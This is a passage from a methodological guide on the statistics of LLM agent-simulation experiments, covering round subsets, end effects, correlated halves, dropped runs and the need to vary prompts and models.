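No subset reverses either difference, but the sizes vary a lot. GPT's lead in the Volunteer's Dilemma comes mostly from the first round, in which every Claude group failed to produce a volunteer. Over the other nine rounds the lead averages 0.20, with a standard error of 0.19 if the rounds are treated as independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger because all nine rounds come from the same runs, so there is little evidence that the two models differ after the first round.

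In Public Goods, Claude has no advantage in the first five rounds and a large one in the last five, so the overall figure of +0.44 describes neither half. Its groups' payoffs rise from 5.00 to 6.07 over the game, while GPT's fall from 5.50 in the second round to 5.03 in the last. The odd–even split and the single deletions don't show this change, because each subset mixes early and late rounds.

### How many rounds to drop

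Engineers who simulate queues and factories delete a warm-up period before estimating the long-run average. A simulated shop opens with no customers, so waiting times at first are shorter than usual. A common way to choose the cut is to average the outcome at each time step over all runs, smooth the curve and cut where it levels off, using the same cut for every run. A later cut removes more of the start-up bias but leaves less data.

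Simulation analysts keep the start-up period when the real system also starts empty, as a shop does every morning. Likewise, the first round is part of the result for a team of agents that meets once for a short task. For agents that will work together for months, a long-run average is more useful.

Start-up behavior can last several rounds. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a game in which two agents, as competing producers, choose their output. Both began at 5.0, the level at which neither could gain by changing alone. One agent cut its output to 4.0 in the second round, the other followed in the third, and by the fifth both had settled at 3.75, the best level for the pair. Dropping only the first round would leave three rounds of transition in the average.

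Sometimes no cutoff round is suitable. Claude's payoffs in Public Goods were still rising in the tenth round, so no subset of those ten rounds gives its long-run average.

Researchers who study people often discard early rounds as practice. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model bidders with people in published auction experiments. Where people had played repeated auctions, the paper uses results from after the learning period, as the original studies did, for example by dropping the first three rounds.

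### When agents know the end is coming

A selfish player has no reason to cooperate in the last round of a game, because there is no future cooperation to protect. If both players expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. People follow it only partly. The economists Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported in 1986 that experienced players of ten-round prisoner's dilemmas tended to cooperate until shortly before the end, and that they stopped cooperating earlier as they played more games.

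Chupilkin isolated the effect of a known end in the security dilemma. Every game could last at most ten periods, but agents in the baseline were told only that the number was unknown, while agents in another condition were told it was exactly ten. Knowing the length raised the share of games ending in an attack from 65% to 100%. Of the 80 games with a known length, 60 had their first attack in the first period and only one in the tenth. Dropping the last period would therefore have left this end effect almost intact, so a round subset can't reveal such an effect the way hiding the length can.

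Cooperation can also decline late in a game for reasons unrelated to its approaching end. In the ten-round games of *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation collapsed in the final rounds as the agents' choices became more alike. If it also collapsed in those rounds among agents who didn't know the game's length, gradual loss of trust would be a better explanation than knowing when the game would end.

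Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, told pairs of agents that they would play ten rounds, then compared cooperation in the last round with cooperation in single-round games. Cooperation was generally lower in the last round, except between two agents with cooperative instructions. The researchers conclude that repetition often discourages cooperation. But an end effect is most likely in the last round, so this comparison can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of knowing when the game will end.

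Hiding the number of rounds from the agents also makes odd results easier to interpret. In the Volunteer's Dilemma run by Shi and colleagues, GPT's average payoff fell from −0.67 in the ninth round to −1.53 in the tenth. Chance is a more likely explanation than an end effect, because the prompts didn't include the number of rounds and, with 20 runs, three more groups without a volunteer are enough to produce the drop. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues told their agents that the number of rounds was undetermined.

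Some experiments study the end effect itself. Shah and colleagues simulated online auctions with ten bidding periods. When the auction closed at a fixed time, 63% of the decisive bids came in the last period, compared with 7% when a late winning bid extended the auction. Real bidders on eBay and early Amazon showed the same pattern. A check that dropped the last period would remove most of the behavior under study.

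### Fifteen auctions without a clear trend

Shah and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o learns over 15 rounds of sealed-bid auctions. The bidders saw the results of earlier rounds, and their prompts encouraged them to learn from these. The outcome measure is the average distance between a bid and the theoretically best bid, relative to the average best bid.

| Auction | First five rounds | Last five rounds | p |
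|---|---|---|---|
| First-price (the winner pays their own bid) | 0.2523 | 0.2524 | 0.997 |
| Second-price (the winner pays the second-highest bid) | 0.1282 | 0.1447 | 0.33 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that bidding stayed remarkably stable. The first-price averages show no sign of a change, but in the second-price auction the distance grew by 13%. The published p-values are consistent with a comparison of five round averages with five others. If that was the test, the 95% interval for the change runs from a decrease of about 16% to an increase of about 42%.

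The result is therefore compatible with no change, some learning or a marked deterioration. A trend test over all 15 rounds is also inconclusive. The rank correlation between round number and distance was 0.40 (p = 0.14), but with 15 points it would need to be about 0.52 to reach significance. Showing stability would require an equivalence test, and the second-price auction would fail one with a 20% margin.

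The average distance can also stay constant when behavior changes. A bidder that moves from bidding 10% too high to bidding 10% too low has the same distance before and after.

### Why the two halves usually agree

Researchers sometimes present agreement between early and late rounds as if the experiment had succeeded twice. But both halves come from the same runs, so each run contributes its good or bad luck to both. A simple model shows how much this matters:

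outcome in one round = condition mean + run component + round noise

The run component is the same in every round of a run and differs between runs. The round noise is new each time. Let their variances be V_run and V_round. The average of h rounds then has variance V_run + V_round/h. Two halves of the same run share only the run component, so their covariance is V_run and their correlation is

ρ = V_run / (V_run + V_round/h)

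As an illustration, take V_run = 0.8, V_round = 0.2 and halves of five rounds. The correlation is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.04), or 0.95.

The effect in each half is a difference between averages over n runs per condition. Averaging over runs divides the variances and the covariance by the same n, so the correlation between the two effects is still 0.95, however many runs there are. If the condition has no true effect and the outcomes are normal, both effects scatter around zero, and they have the same sign with probability

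1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π = 0.90

Two independent experiments would agree in sign only half the time. The next table varies the illustrative numbers, keeping the total variance at 1:

| Share of variance from the run component | Same sign with no effect, halves of 5 rounds | Same sign with no effect, halves of 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 97% |

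More rounds make the check easier to pass, because they average out the noise that could make the halves differ but don't reduce the run component. When 90% of null effects pass, a pass multiplies the odds in favor of a real effect by at most 1/0.90, or about 1.1. Deleting each of the ten rounds in turn is an even weaker check, because with the same variances and no effect, the sign stays the same through all ten deletions about 93% of the time.

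Requiring significance in both halves is a weaker check than it seems, because the two halves' results are correlated. If the correlation is 0.95 and there is no true effect, then when the first half is significant, the second half has about a 70% chance of being significant in the same direction. An independent experiment would have a 2.5% chance.

Subsets of rounds from the same simulations share even more data when they overlap. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) tested forecasts of agents' opinions over the first 3, 6 and 12 rounds of the same simulations, and described the results as nested, not independent. Some agreement between them is guaranteed because the first three rounds are part of the first six.

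### Neighboring rounds that resemble each other

The model assumes that noise in one round doesn't influence the next. In a conversation or a repeated game it usually does, because agents respond to what just happened. Suppose there is no lasting run component, but the noise in neighboring rounds has a correlation of 0.8, which falls to 0.64 for rounds two apart, 0.51 for rounds three apart, and so on. With ten rounds and no effect, the first and second halves agree in sign 67% of the time. The odd and even rounds agree more often, 89% of the time, because every odd round is next to an even round with similar noise.

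Leaving a gap reduces this overlap. If the researcher compares only the first three rounds with the last three, the agreement falls to 58%. A gap doesn't help against a run component, because that component is as strong in round 10 as in round 1.

Correlated noise makes little difference when the run component is large. In the example with variances of 0.8 and 0.2, adding correlated noise lowers the agreement between halves from 90% to 87%, because averaging removes less noise when rounds resemble each other.

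### Runs that end early

Later rounds can come from a different set of runs than earlier ones. Chupilkin's games stop at the first attack, so only the peaceful ones reach the second period:

| | Baseline | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Games started | 80 | 80 |
| Attack in period 1 | 51 (64%) | 33 (41%) |
| Games that reached period 2 | 29 | 47 |
| Attack in a later period | 1 (3%) | 1 (2%) |

Dropping the first period would shrink the effect of communication from −22.5 percentage points to about −1. That comparison is misleading because, among the games that reach the second period, the two conditions no longer differ only in the treatment. The model Sonnet never attacked in either condition, so its share rises from 25% of games at the start to 69% of the surviving baseline games and 43% of the surviving games with messages.

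The entire difference of 22.5 points arises in the first period, when agents choose before they have seen any of each other's messages. It must therefore come from something other than the content of the messages, such as the agents' expectation of being able to communicate or the changed wording of the prompt.

Technical failures can remove runs in the same way. In *RevengeBench* (2026), where agents try to work out the strategies of game-playing programs, 14 of 75 runs of one game stopped early. Typical causes in the benchmark were code that crashed and agents that exceeded their text limit or budget. The researchers kept these runs because they considered it a real weakness when a model breaks its own run. They acknowledged that the scores mix ordinary noise with failed runs.

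The safest remedy is to use an outcome that every run has, no matter when it ends, such as whether an attack ever occurred or the total payoff with a stated value for missing rounds. Researchers who report results by round should also give the number of runs still going in each round and condition.

### Resampling runs with their rounds attached

A round-subset check shows when an effect occurs, and resampling whole runs shows how uncertain it is. A researcher can combine them as follows:

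1. For every run, compute the average over the early rounds, the average over the late rounds, and the late average minus the early one.
2. Redraw whole runs with replacement within each condition, keeping the three numbers from a run together.
3. In each resample, compute the effect in the early rounds, the effect in the late rounds, and the change between them.
4. Report an interval for each of the three.

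The interval for the change tests for learning or drift. Comparing the two halves by eye, or noting that only one is significant, doesn't test whether they differ. With few runs, a t interval or an exact permutation test on the late-minus-early differences is better than a percentile interval, for the same reasons as with whole-run averages.

Changes within runs can be easier to detect than the effect itself, because subtracting the early average from the late one cancels the run component. In the illustration with a run variance of 0.8 and a round variance of 0.2, the average over all ten rounds has variance 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 0.82, but the difference between the averages of the last five and first five rounds has variance 2 × 0.2/5 = 0.08. By the sample-size formula, detecting a change in the effect then takes about a tenth as many runs as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

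For the Public Goods comparison, this would mean computing 20 late-minus-early differences for Claude and 20 for GPT, then comparing the two sets. The gap between the models grew by 0.88 in the published round averages, but estimating how much of that growth might be chance requires the 40 individual runs. The researcher should also choose the split before seeing the results, since picking rounds that favor an effect exaggerates it. Itkin did this in a final test on 24 new statements, deciding before collecting responses that the main scores would cover rounds 4 to 6.

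## Why more runs of one model and prompt do not make a result general

The bootstrap, leave-one-out and round-subset checks all reuse the data of a finished experiment. If every run used the same model and prompts, so does every resample and subset. The checks can help show whether an effect like Greenfield's +0.917 would recur in new runs and whether it depends on one run or a few rounds, but not whether it holds for other models and prompts.

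### Four parts of an observed effect

Suppose a researcher makes a claim about many models and many ways of wording the instructions, but tests one model with one prompt. The result is a sum:

observed effect = average effect + model part + prompt part + run noise

The **average effect** is the mean over all the models and prompts that the claim covers. The **model part** is the difference between this model's effect, averaged over prompts, and that mean. The **prompt part** is the further difference from using this particular prompt on this model. **Run noise** is the random variation between individual runs.

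A prompt matters only if it changes the difference between the two conditions. Wording that raises the outcome by 10 points in both conditions leaves that difference, and so the effect, unchanged.

If V_model and V_prompt are the variances of the model and prompt parts, and SD is the standard deviation between runs, then an experiment with n runs per condition scatters around the average effect with variance

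V_model + V_prompt + 2 × SD²/n

Only the last term contains n. The noise is independent across runs, so it averages out. The model part and the prompt part are the same in every run, so averaging leaves them unchanged.

The three checks can't detect how much a result depends on the model or the prompt. A bootstrap resample of Greenfield contains only runs of the same Qwen model with the same briefs. Leaving out a run removes only that run's noise. A subset of rounds may show that the effect grows or shrinks during a run, but every round still comes from the same model and prompt.

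V_prompt cannot be estimated from data on one prompt, because estimating a variance requires at least two values and one prompt provides only one. The spread between runs cannot be used instead, since runs can agree almost perfectly under a prompt that gives an unusual result.

### A thousand runs of one prompt

As an illustration, let the SD between runs be 10 points and let the effect vary between prompts with an SD of 15 points. Leave differences between models aside. With 10 runs per condition, the run noise has a standard error of

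10 × √(2/10) = 4.5 points

and this is the figure the researcher would report. For a claim about prompts in general, the standard error is

√(4.5² + 15²) = 15.7 points

| Runs per condition | Reported standard error | Standard error for prompts in general | How often the reported 95% interval contains the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 15.7 | 42% |
| 100 | 1.4 | 15.1 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 15.0 | 5% |

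The last column assumes normal distributions. Extra runs make the interval less likely to contain the average effect, because it shrinks around a value that is typically about 15 points from that average. If the effect averaged zero over all prompts, 58% of experiments with 10 runs per condition would produce a significant result, as would 95% of those with 1,000. Most of these effects would be real for the prompt tested, but their direction would depend on which prompt the researcher happened to write.

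If the between-prompt SD were 1 point instead of 15, accounting for differences between prompts would raise the standard error for 10 runs only from 4.5 to 4.6, and ignoring them would do no harm. The argument therefore matters only if results differ greatly between models and prompts.

### One persona in three formats

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, measured how much a prompt's layout can matter. Their agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In every round, each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

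Each agent's prompt includes a persona, a short description of the character it should play. Here it is a strategic player who wants to maximize its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's behavior. The researchers wrote three versions of this persona, as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a small table. They ran each version 30 times and counted each run as one observation.

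When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, agents with the bulleted persona cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents with the prose persona. The same format change made a difference of about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2.

An October 2026 follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gives the underlying rates for GPT-5.2. Cooperation was 98.2% with prose personas and 23.0% with bulleted ones, a difference of 75.2 percentage points (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3). The follow-up also prints the personas, which differ slightly in wording as well as layout, though few researchers would expect either difference to matter. For example, the prose version mentions "staying competitive" at the end of a sentence, while the bulleted version has a separate line telling the agent to stay strategic and competitive.

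Suppose two teams study whether GPT-5.2 cooperates, each using a different one of these formats. The first team's average of 98.2% would have a standard error of at most 2.5 points, because 30 rates that average so close to 100% can't vary much. The second team's average of 23.0% would have a standard error of at most 7.8 points. Each result would look secure when its team resampled or deleted runs, yet the teams would reach opposite conclusions.

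Changing how the prompt presented the history of the game mattered much less. Ye and colleagues presented it as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. In the follow-up's figures for two agents, the largest resulting change in cooperation was 6.2 points for GPT-5.2, 1.0 for DeepSeek and 13.8 for Gemini, though the change for Gemini was not significant.

### Playing a copy or a fixed opponent

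The follow-up suggests that testing a prompt on a single agent before using it in a group can overstate or understate the prompt's effect. Ye and colleagues had each model play against four fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. They averaged the size of the format's effect across the four strategies and compared it with the effect when two copies of the model played each other.

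| Model | Prose or bullets: fixed opponents | Prose or bullets: a copy | Prose or table: fixed opponents | Prose or table: a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

The figures are percentage-point differences in cooperation. The effect of switching from prose to bullets was larger between copies in three of the models and smaller in DeepSeek. Feedback could plausibly explain the larger effects. If a persona makes an agent slightly more likely to defect, that agent can provoke a defection in return, and both then have less reason to cooperate.

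Switching from prose to a table had the opposite pattern in GPT-5.2. Against an opponent that always cooperates, agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with prose, which is the difference between defecting in every round (5 points) and cooperating in every round (3 points). Yet two agents with the table cooperated with each other about 97% of the time. The table would therefore have looked like the riskier change in a test against fixed opponents, while the bullets would have looked riskier in a test between copies.

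Some of the apparent amplification may come from two differences between the settings rather than from feedback. When copies play each other, both agents receive the new format, while against a fixed opponent only one does. The average over fixed opponents also includes one that always defects, which gives an agent little reason to cooperate under any format. These differences don't affect the practical conclusion that sensitivity in one setting is a poor guide to sensitivity in another.

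Ye and colleagues found a subtler change in a simulated social network where 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation post and reply for 15 rounds. Rewriting GPT-5.2's personas from bullets to prose left 99.7% of the agents' choices between posting, reposting, replying and staying silent unchanged. But agents replied to and reposted agents with other opinions more often, and the network's tendency to link like-minded agents fell by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. This tendency fell by only 0.035 for Gemini and did not change significantly for the other two models.

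### From different outcomes to different effects

The persona results show that formatting can change how much agents cooperate. But a change that shifts the outcome equally in both conditions cancels out when they are compared. The prompt and model parts are large only if the difference between conditions varies across prompts or models.

The same experiments offer an example for models. One set of game instructions used the ordinary terms "cooperate" and "defect", and another described the choice in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other participant. With two agents, the moral version changed cooperation by these amounts:

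| Model | Effect of moral wording, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −9.0 |

The first two effects are significant and the last two are not. A team that used only GPT-5.2 would conclude that moral language makes agents much more cooperative, and would probably conclude the same after a thousand more runs. The average effect across the four models is +3.3.

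The Greenfield effect also varies between models. It was +0.917 on the original Qwen model and +0.112 on GPT-4.1-mini, a gap almost five times the standard error estimated from the original runs.

A change of prompt can reverse an effect. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) compares answers in English and Norwegian from five LLMs. English answers were about 224 words longer than Norwegian ones when the prompt was in English, but the fitted statistical model implies that they were about 76 words shorter when the prompt was in Norwegian. A study with only English prompts would have found that models write less in Norwegian, and collecting more answers would have made that finding look more certain.

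Smaller edits can do the same. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes work by Oh and Demberg on moral dilemmas in which relabeling the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences.

### When wording matters little

Other evidence suggests that models are often insensitive to minor rewording. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts and collected 100 answers for each combination of model and prompt, then split the variation in the answers into the same kinds of parts:

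| Source of variation | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Particular combinations of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 34% |

Repeated runs account for 11% of the variation in originality (the last row). Averaging 100 answers reduces that 11% to about 0.1% but leaves the other 89% unchanged. More runs help considerably with the number of ideas, where repeated runs account for a third of the variation.

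The 36% comes mostly from the five of the ten prompts that used a distinct strategy, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet or warning it against generic ideas. Four others made minor changes to the basic prompt: a paraphrase, a different order, random typing errors and a ban on titles and colons. These four produced ideas about as original as those from the basic prompt. The ban did reduce the number of ideas, so an apparently harmless instruction about format can affect one outcome and not another.

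The result for minor changes is an average over 12 models. If a paraphrase raised originality in some models and lowered it in others, much of the change would cancel out. The result is therefore compatible with the large differences that Ye and colleagues found within particular models.

Some of the prompt sensitivity reported in older work comes from how answers were scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Many benchmarks accept only answers in an expected form, so a correct answer that is worded differently counts as wrong, and a new template can lower the score without making the model less accurate. When another model judged whether the answers were correct, scores varied much less between templates and the models' ranking was more consistent.

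This explanation fits questions with a correct answer better than it fits games, where the agent's move is the outcome. Scoring could still affect the results of the prisoner's dilemma experiment. If the software could not read an agent's reply after one retry, it recorded a defection, so a format that produced more unreadable replies would make agents look less cooperative. The researchers logged these failures, so it is possible to check whether this happened.

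Better scoring does not remove every problem on benchmarks either. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates the examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that larger models tend to be less sensitive to rewording, but that even high-performing models can do much worse under the least favorable wording, and that this wording is hard to predict.

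Some effects persist across many prompts. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), the political slant of supposedly neutral passages depended on the language of the prompt. The researchers drew ten prompts at random from a set of 125 for each combination of model, language and topic. The pattern across languages and topics barely changed (correlation 0.987) after they adjusted for which aspect of a topic each prompt asked about. The study can't isolate the effect of a single wording, but a result based on many wordings depends much less on any one of them.

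Prompt wording is likely to matter most when two actions are both defensible and each choice affects the next, as in many multi-agent experiments. One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the persona prompt tells the agent to pursue both long-term payoff and exploitation. Wording is likely to matter least when the task largely determines the answer and the scoring accepts any correct form of it.

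### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists faced this problem before language models existed. Suppose a researcher asks 50 people to read 20 nouns and 20 verbs aloud and finds that they read the nouns faster. Testing another 500 people would show more precisely how fast people read those 40 words, but not whether people read nouns faster in general, because the chosen nouns might happen to be shorter or more common than the verbs.

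Clark named the mistake in 1973, in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Statisticians call a factor **fixed** when the conclusion concerns only the levels in the study, and **random** when those levels stand for a larger population. The fallacy is to analyze the words as fixed and then draw a conclusion about the language. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) explains that the field responded by moving to mixed-effects models, which estimate variation between people and between words together. Judd, Westfall and Kenny made the corresponding case for social psychology in 2012, in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology*.

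Haase and colleagues apply the idea to studies that take one answer per prompt and attribute every difference to the prompts. Running one prompt many times avoids that mistake, but researchers can still make a similar one by treating that prompt as representative of all prompts. The reading study used 20 nouns and 20 verbs, so a better analysis can estimate how much words differ and widen the interval accordingly. An experiment with one prompt has no data on how much prompts differ, so the researcher has to collect new data under other prompts.

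Counting runs of one prompt as independent evidence about prompts in general is also a form of pseudoreplication. Runs that share a prompt are correlated, like agents that share a discussion, so the design effect for a claim about prompts grows with the number of runs per prompt.

A general claim should state which prompts it covers, such as any clear paraphrase of the same instructions, because "prompts in general" is not a well-defined population. The variance between prompts depends on which ones are included. In the bottle experiment, the part of the variance in originality due to the prompt would be much smaller for the four minor variations than for the full set of ten prompts. One prompt is still not enough to support a general claim, because even a narrow population contains more than one wording.

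### Claims about one setup

A researcher can avoid the problem by making a narrower claim. If the claim is only that discussion makes eight copies of this Qwen model drift under these briefs, differences between models and prompts are no longer a source of error. The run-based standard error is then correct, and more runs make the estimate more precise. Lin recommends limiting the claim this way when researchers have tested only one format, with wording such as "Under this exact wording, manipulation X affects output Y."

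Claims about one model and prompt can be valuable. A company about to release an agent with one fixed prompt needs to know how that agent behaves, and results for other prompts matter less. One setup is also enough to refute a universal claim. For example, a single reproducible case of agents colluding disproves the claim that they never do.

A claim limited to one model and prompt should stay limited in the title and abstract. These often refer to "LLM agents", which leads readers to take the result as a fact about such agents in general. Ye and colleagues argue that stronger claims need more evidence. An exploratory study that suggests a hypothesis needs the least, a study that explains why a collective outcome arises needs more, and one that recommends a policy needs the most. For claims about language-model agents in general, they ask for evidence from several leading models. Zheng and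 colleagues list varying the model family, "with full version records", among the next steps for their own work.

A paper that limits its claim to one model and prompt also needs to report the exact prompt. A bulleted list changed how GPT-5.2 behaved, so a paraphrase of the persona doesn't give enough detail for anyone to repeat the experiment.

### When the named model changes

Even a claim about one model and one prompt assumes that the model's name always refers to the same model. Many researchers use hosted models, which the provider runs on its own servers and can change without notice. Lin warns that GPT-4 in March may differ substantially from GPT-4 in September, including in its response to identical prompts, so evidence about a model's reliability applies only to the version tested.

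The model's name also covers more than the trained network. Haase and colleagues point out that their "model" part combines the network with the provider's default settings, hidden instructions and servers.

A thousand runs in one week all use the same model version, just as they all use the same prompt. They can show precisely how the model behaved that week, but not whether a claim about it will still be true next year.

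The two papers by Ye and colleagues contain an instructive discrepancy. Both describe the same social-network simulation on GPT-5.2, with 30 runs per condition and, as far as the descriptions show, the same settings. They measure how strongly agents interact with others of the same opinion:

| Change to the simulation | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see 10 posts in place of 5 | +0.030 (p = 0.014) | +0.001 (not significant) |
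| Agents are active with probability 0.5 in place of 0.3 | Not significant | +0.068 (p < 0.001) |

Chance could explain the first row, because the p-value of 0.014 was one of many and the researchers had not corrected it for multiple comparisons. Chance is a less likely explanation for the second row, because the October interval runs from 0.041 to 0.095 and 30 earlier runs should usually have detected an effect of that size. A change in the hosted model, the simulation software or the analysis could also be responsible. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without a record of the exact version used for each set of runs.

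A model's behavior does not always change over time; Lin also describes a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a personality questionnaire stayed stable for about four months, across two versions. Researchers can look for changes by recording the version identifier and date of every run and by repeating some early baseline runs at the end. Using a model with downloadable weights removes the risk of an unannounced update to the network, although the software that runs it can still change.

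### How cheap runs produce tiny intervals

In studies of people, cost usually limits how narrow an interval can become. Each new participant also brings a different history and temperament, so a larger sample covers more of the population. A new run of a model is cheap, but it differs from earlier runs only by sampling noise. Lin gives the example of a researcher who treats 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 independent participants. The answers may well be independent draws from that model, so 1,000 is a fair count for a claim about the model, but it is far too high for a claim about a population of people or models.

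In the illustration with an SD of 10 points, the half-width of the 95% interval is 1.96 × 10 × √(2/n):

| Runs per condition | Half-width of the 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 |
| 100,000 | 0.088 |

A researcher can make a confidence interval almost as narrow as they like by adding runs. With 1,000 runs per condition, an effect of 1.3 points has an 80% chance of reaching significance, so a trivial quirk of one prompt can easily produce a significant result.

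Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Agentic Economic Modeling*, where they used language models to simulate online shoppers. A real experiment had added new features to some delivery options in some regions of the United States, and the share of same-day deliveries fell by 0.60 percentage points. The researchers wanted to reproduce this result with human data from only a tenth of the regions. The simulated shoppers chose delivery options, and a statistical model trained on the human data corrected their choices.

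They note that simulated choices are so easy to produce that the usual analysis would give an "infinitesimally small confidence interval". So they repeated the whole procedure 20 times, redrawing the simulated shoppers and the regions and retraining the correction each time. The interval then included the uncertainty from having human data for only a few regions.

They tried two kinds of correction and compared both with the real experiment in the regions they had held back:

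| Source | Change in same-day share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Real experiment | −0.60 ± 0.09 |
| First correction | −0.65 ± 0.10 |
| Second correction | −0.39 ± 0.09 |

The second correction's interval is as narrow as the others, but it misses the real result by 0.21 points. All 20 repetitions used the same kind of correction model, so its error was the same each time and could not widen the interval. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bootstrap doesn't capture this kind of error. They could detect it only because they had real data from the held-back regions.

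## Experiments that vary the prompt and the model

Collecting data under other prompts need not take any extra runs, because the researcher can divide the same number of runs among several prompts.

### Dividing ten runs among prompts

Take the earlier illustration, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, a standard deviation of 15 points in the effect between prompts, one model and ten runs per condition. If the researcher writes k prompts and gives each of them r runs per condition, the average of the k effects has variance

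V_prompt/k + 2 × SD²/(k × r)

The product k × r is the total number of runs per condition, so the second term stays at 20 however the researcher divides the ten runs among prompts, but the first term falls from 225 with one prompt to 22.5 with ten.

| Prompts | Runs per condition on each prompt | Standard error, average prompt | Standard error, any single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15.7 | 4.5 |
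| 2 | 5 | 11.5 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 6.5 | 14.1 |

The last column shows that spreading the runs over more prompts makes each prompt's effect less certain. Ten runs per condition on one prompt estimate its effect to within about 9 points, while one run per condition leaves it uncertain by 28. A researcher who cares about only one prompt should therefore use all the runs on it.

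With only one run per condition on each prompt, the researcher also can't separate differences between prompts from run noise. The ten observed effects would have a standard deviation of about 21 points, which includes both. The researcher can compute the standard error of the average without separating them, but needs at least two runs per condition on each prompt to find out how much wording matters.

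Spreading runs across more prompts also reduces the number of runs needed to detect an average effect. For an effect of 10 points and 80% power, the normal approximation gives 34 prompts with one run per condition each, or 20 prompts with ten runs per condition each. The first design takes 34 runs per condition and the second takes 200.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through the same trade-off for language models that grade writing. In simulated data, three models graded 120 written requests with four versions of the grading prompt and five runs of each combination. Repeated runs agreed closely (0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Kishore calculated reliability, the share of the variance in average scores that reflects lasting differences between the requests. A single grade has a reliability of 0.74. Averaging five runs of the same prompt and model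 raises it only to 0.78, but averaging four grades, one for each combination of two prompts and two models, raises it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances used to simulate the data, so the results illustrate the method and are not evidence about real models.

Repetition can be even less useful with real models. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four models act as social media users. Each model saw one statement in five successive news feeds, then rated it alongside statements it had not seen. The researchers built ten sets of feeds for each of 100 statements and ran every set three times. The three ratings were practically identical, even at temperature 1. Differences between sets of feeds accounted for 25% of the variance in ratings, about as much as differences between statements (24%). Running a new set of feeds would therefore have been far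 more informative than running an old one a third time.

### Choosing prompts that represent a stated set

The researcher should describe the set of prompts that the claim covers before writing any prompts. Kishore suggests writing six to ten versions that ask for the same thing but differ in features that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the instructions, the role description and the output format. Two experts should confirm that the versions are equivalent before data collection. Adding a grading criterion to a version changes what it measures, and using near-identical versions understates how much wording matters.

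For a game between agents, the list of features might include three persona formats, two sets of option labels, two orders of the options and two descriptions of the game. The researcher can draw ten of the 24 possible combinations at random, to avoid favoring wordings that seem likely to work. Each chosen prompt should appear in both conditions, with only the treatment changed.

Paraphrases of one template vary the prompt much less. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, compared two ways of measuring the gender that models associate with 22 roles, such as cook or engineer. They either asked the model who usually performs the role in a given country or had it write a script about someone performing it. Scores run from −2 (male) to +2 (female). They used five paraphrases of every script prompt, which swapped verbs such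 as "create" and "draft" and rearranged the sentence.

Switching from questions to scripts lowered the score by 0.23 with English prompts about India, which was not significant, and by 1.36 with Hindi prompts. Both figures average over five paraphrases of the same template. The paraphrases protect against a quirk of one verb, but the five English ones count as a single prompt family when an effect depends on language. A team that tested only those would have missed the larger drop with Hindi prompts.

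### Analyzing one effect per prompt

The simplest analysis is to compute one difference between the conditions for each prompt and treat those differences as the data. With ten prompts, the 95% t interval is the average difference plus or minus 2.26 standard errors, or about 15 points either way in the illustration.

The sign-flip test also applies here, with prompts in place of episodes, and again needs at least six prompts to reach the 5% level.

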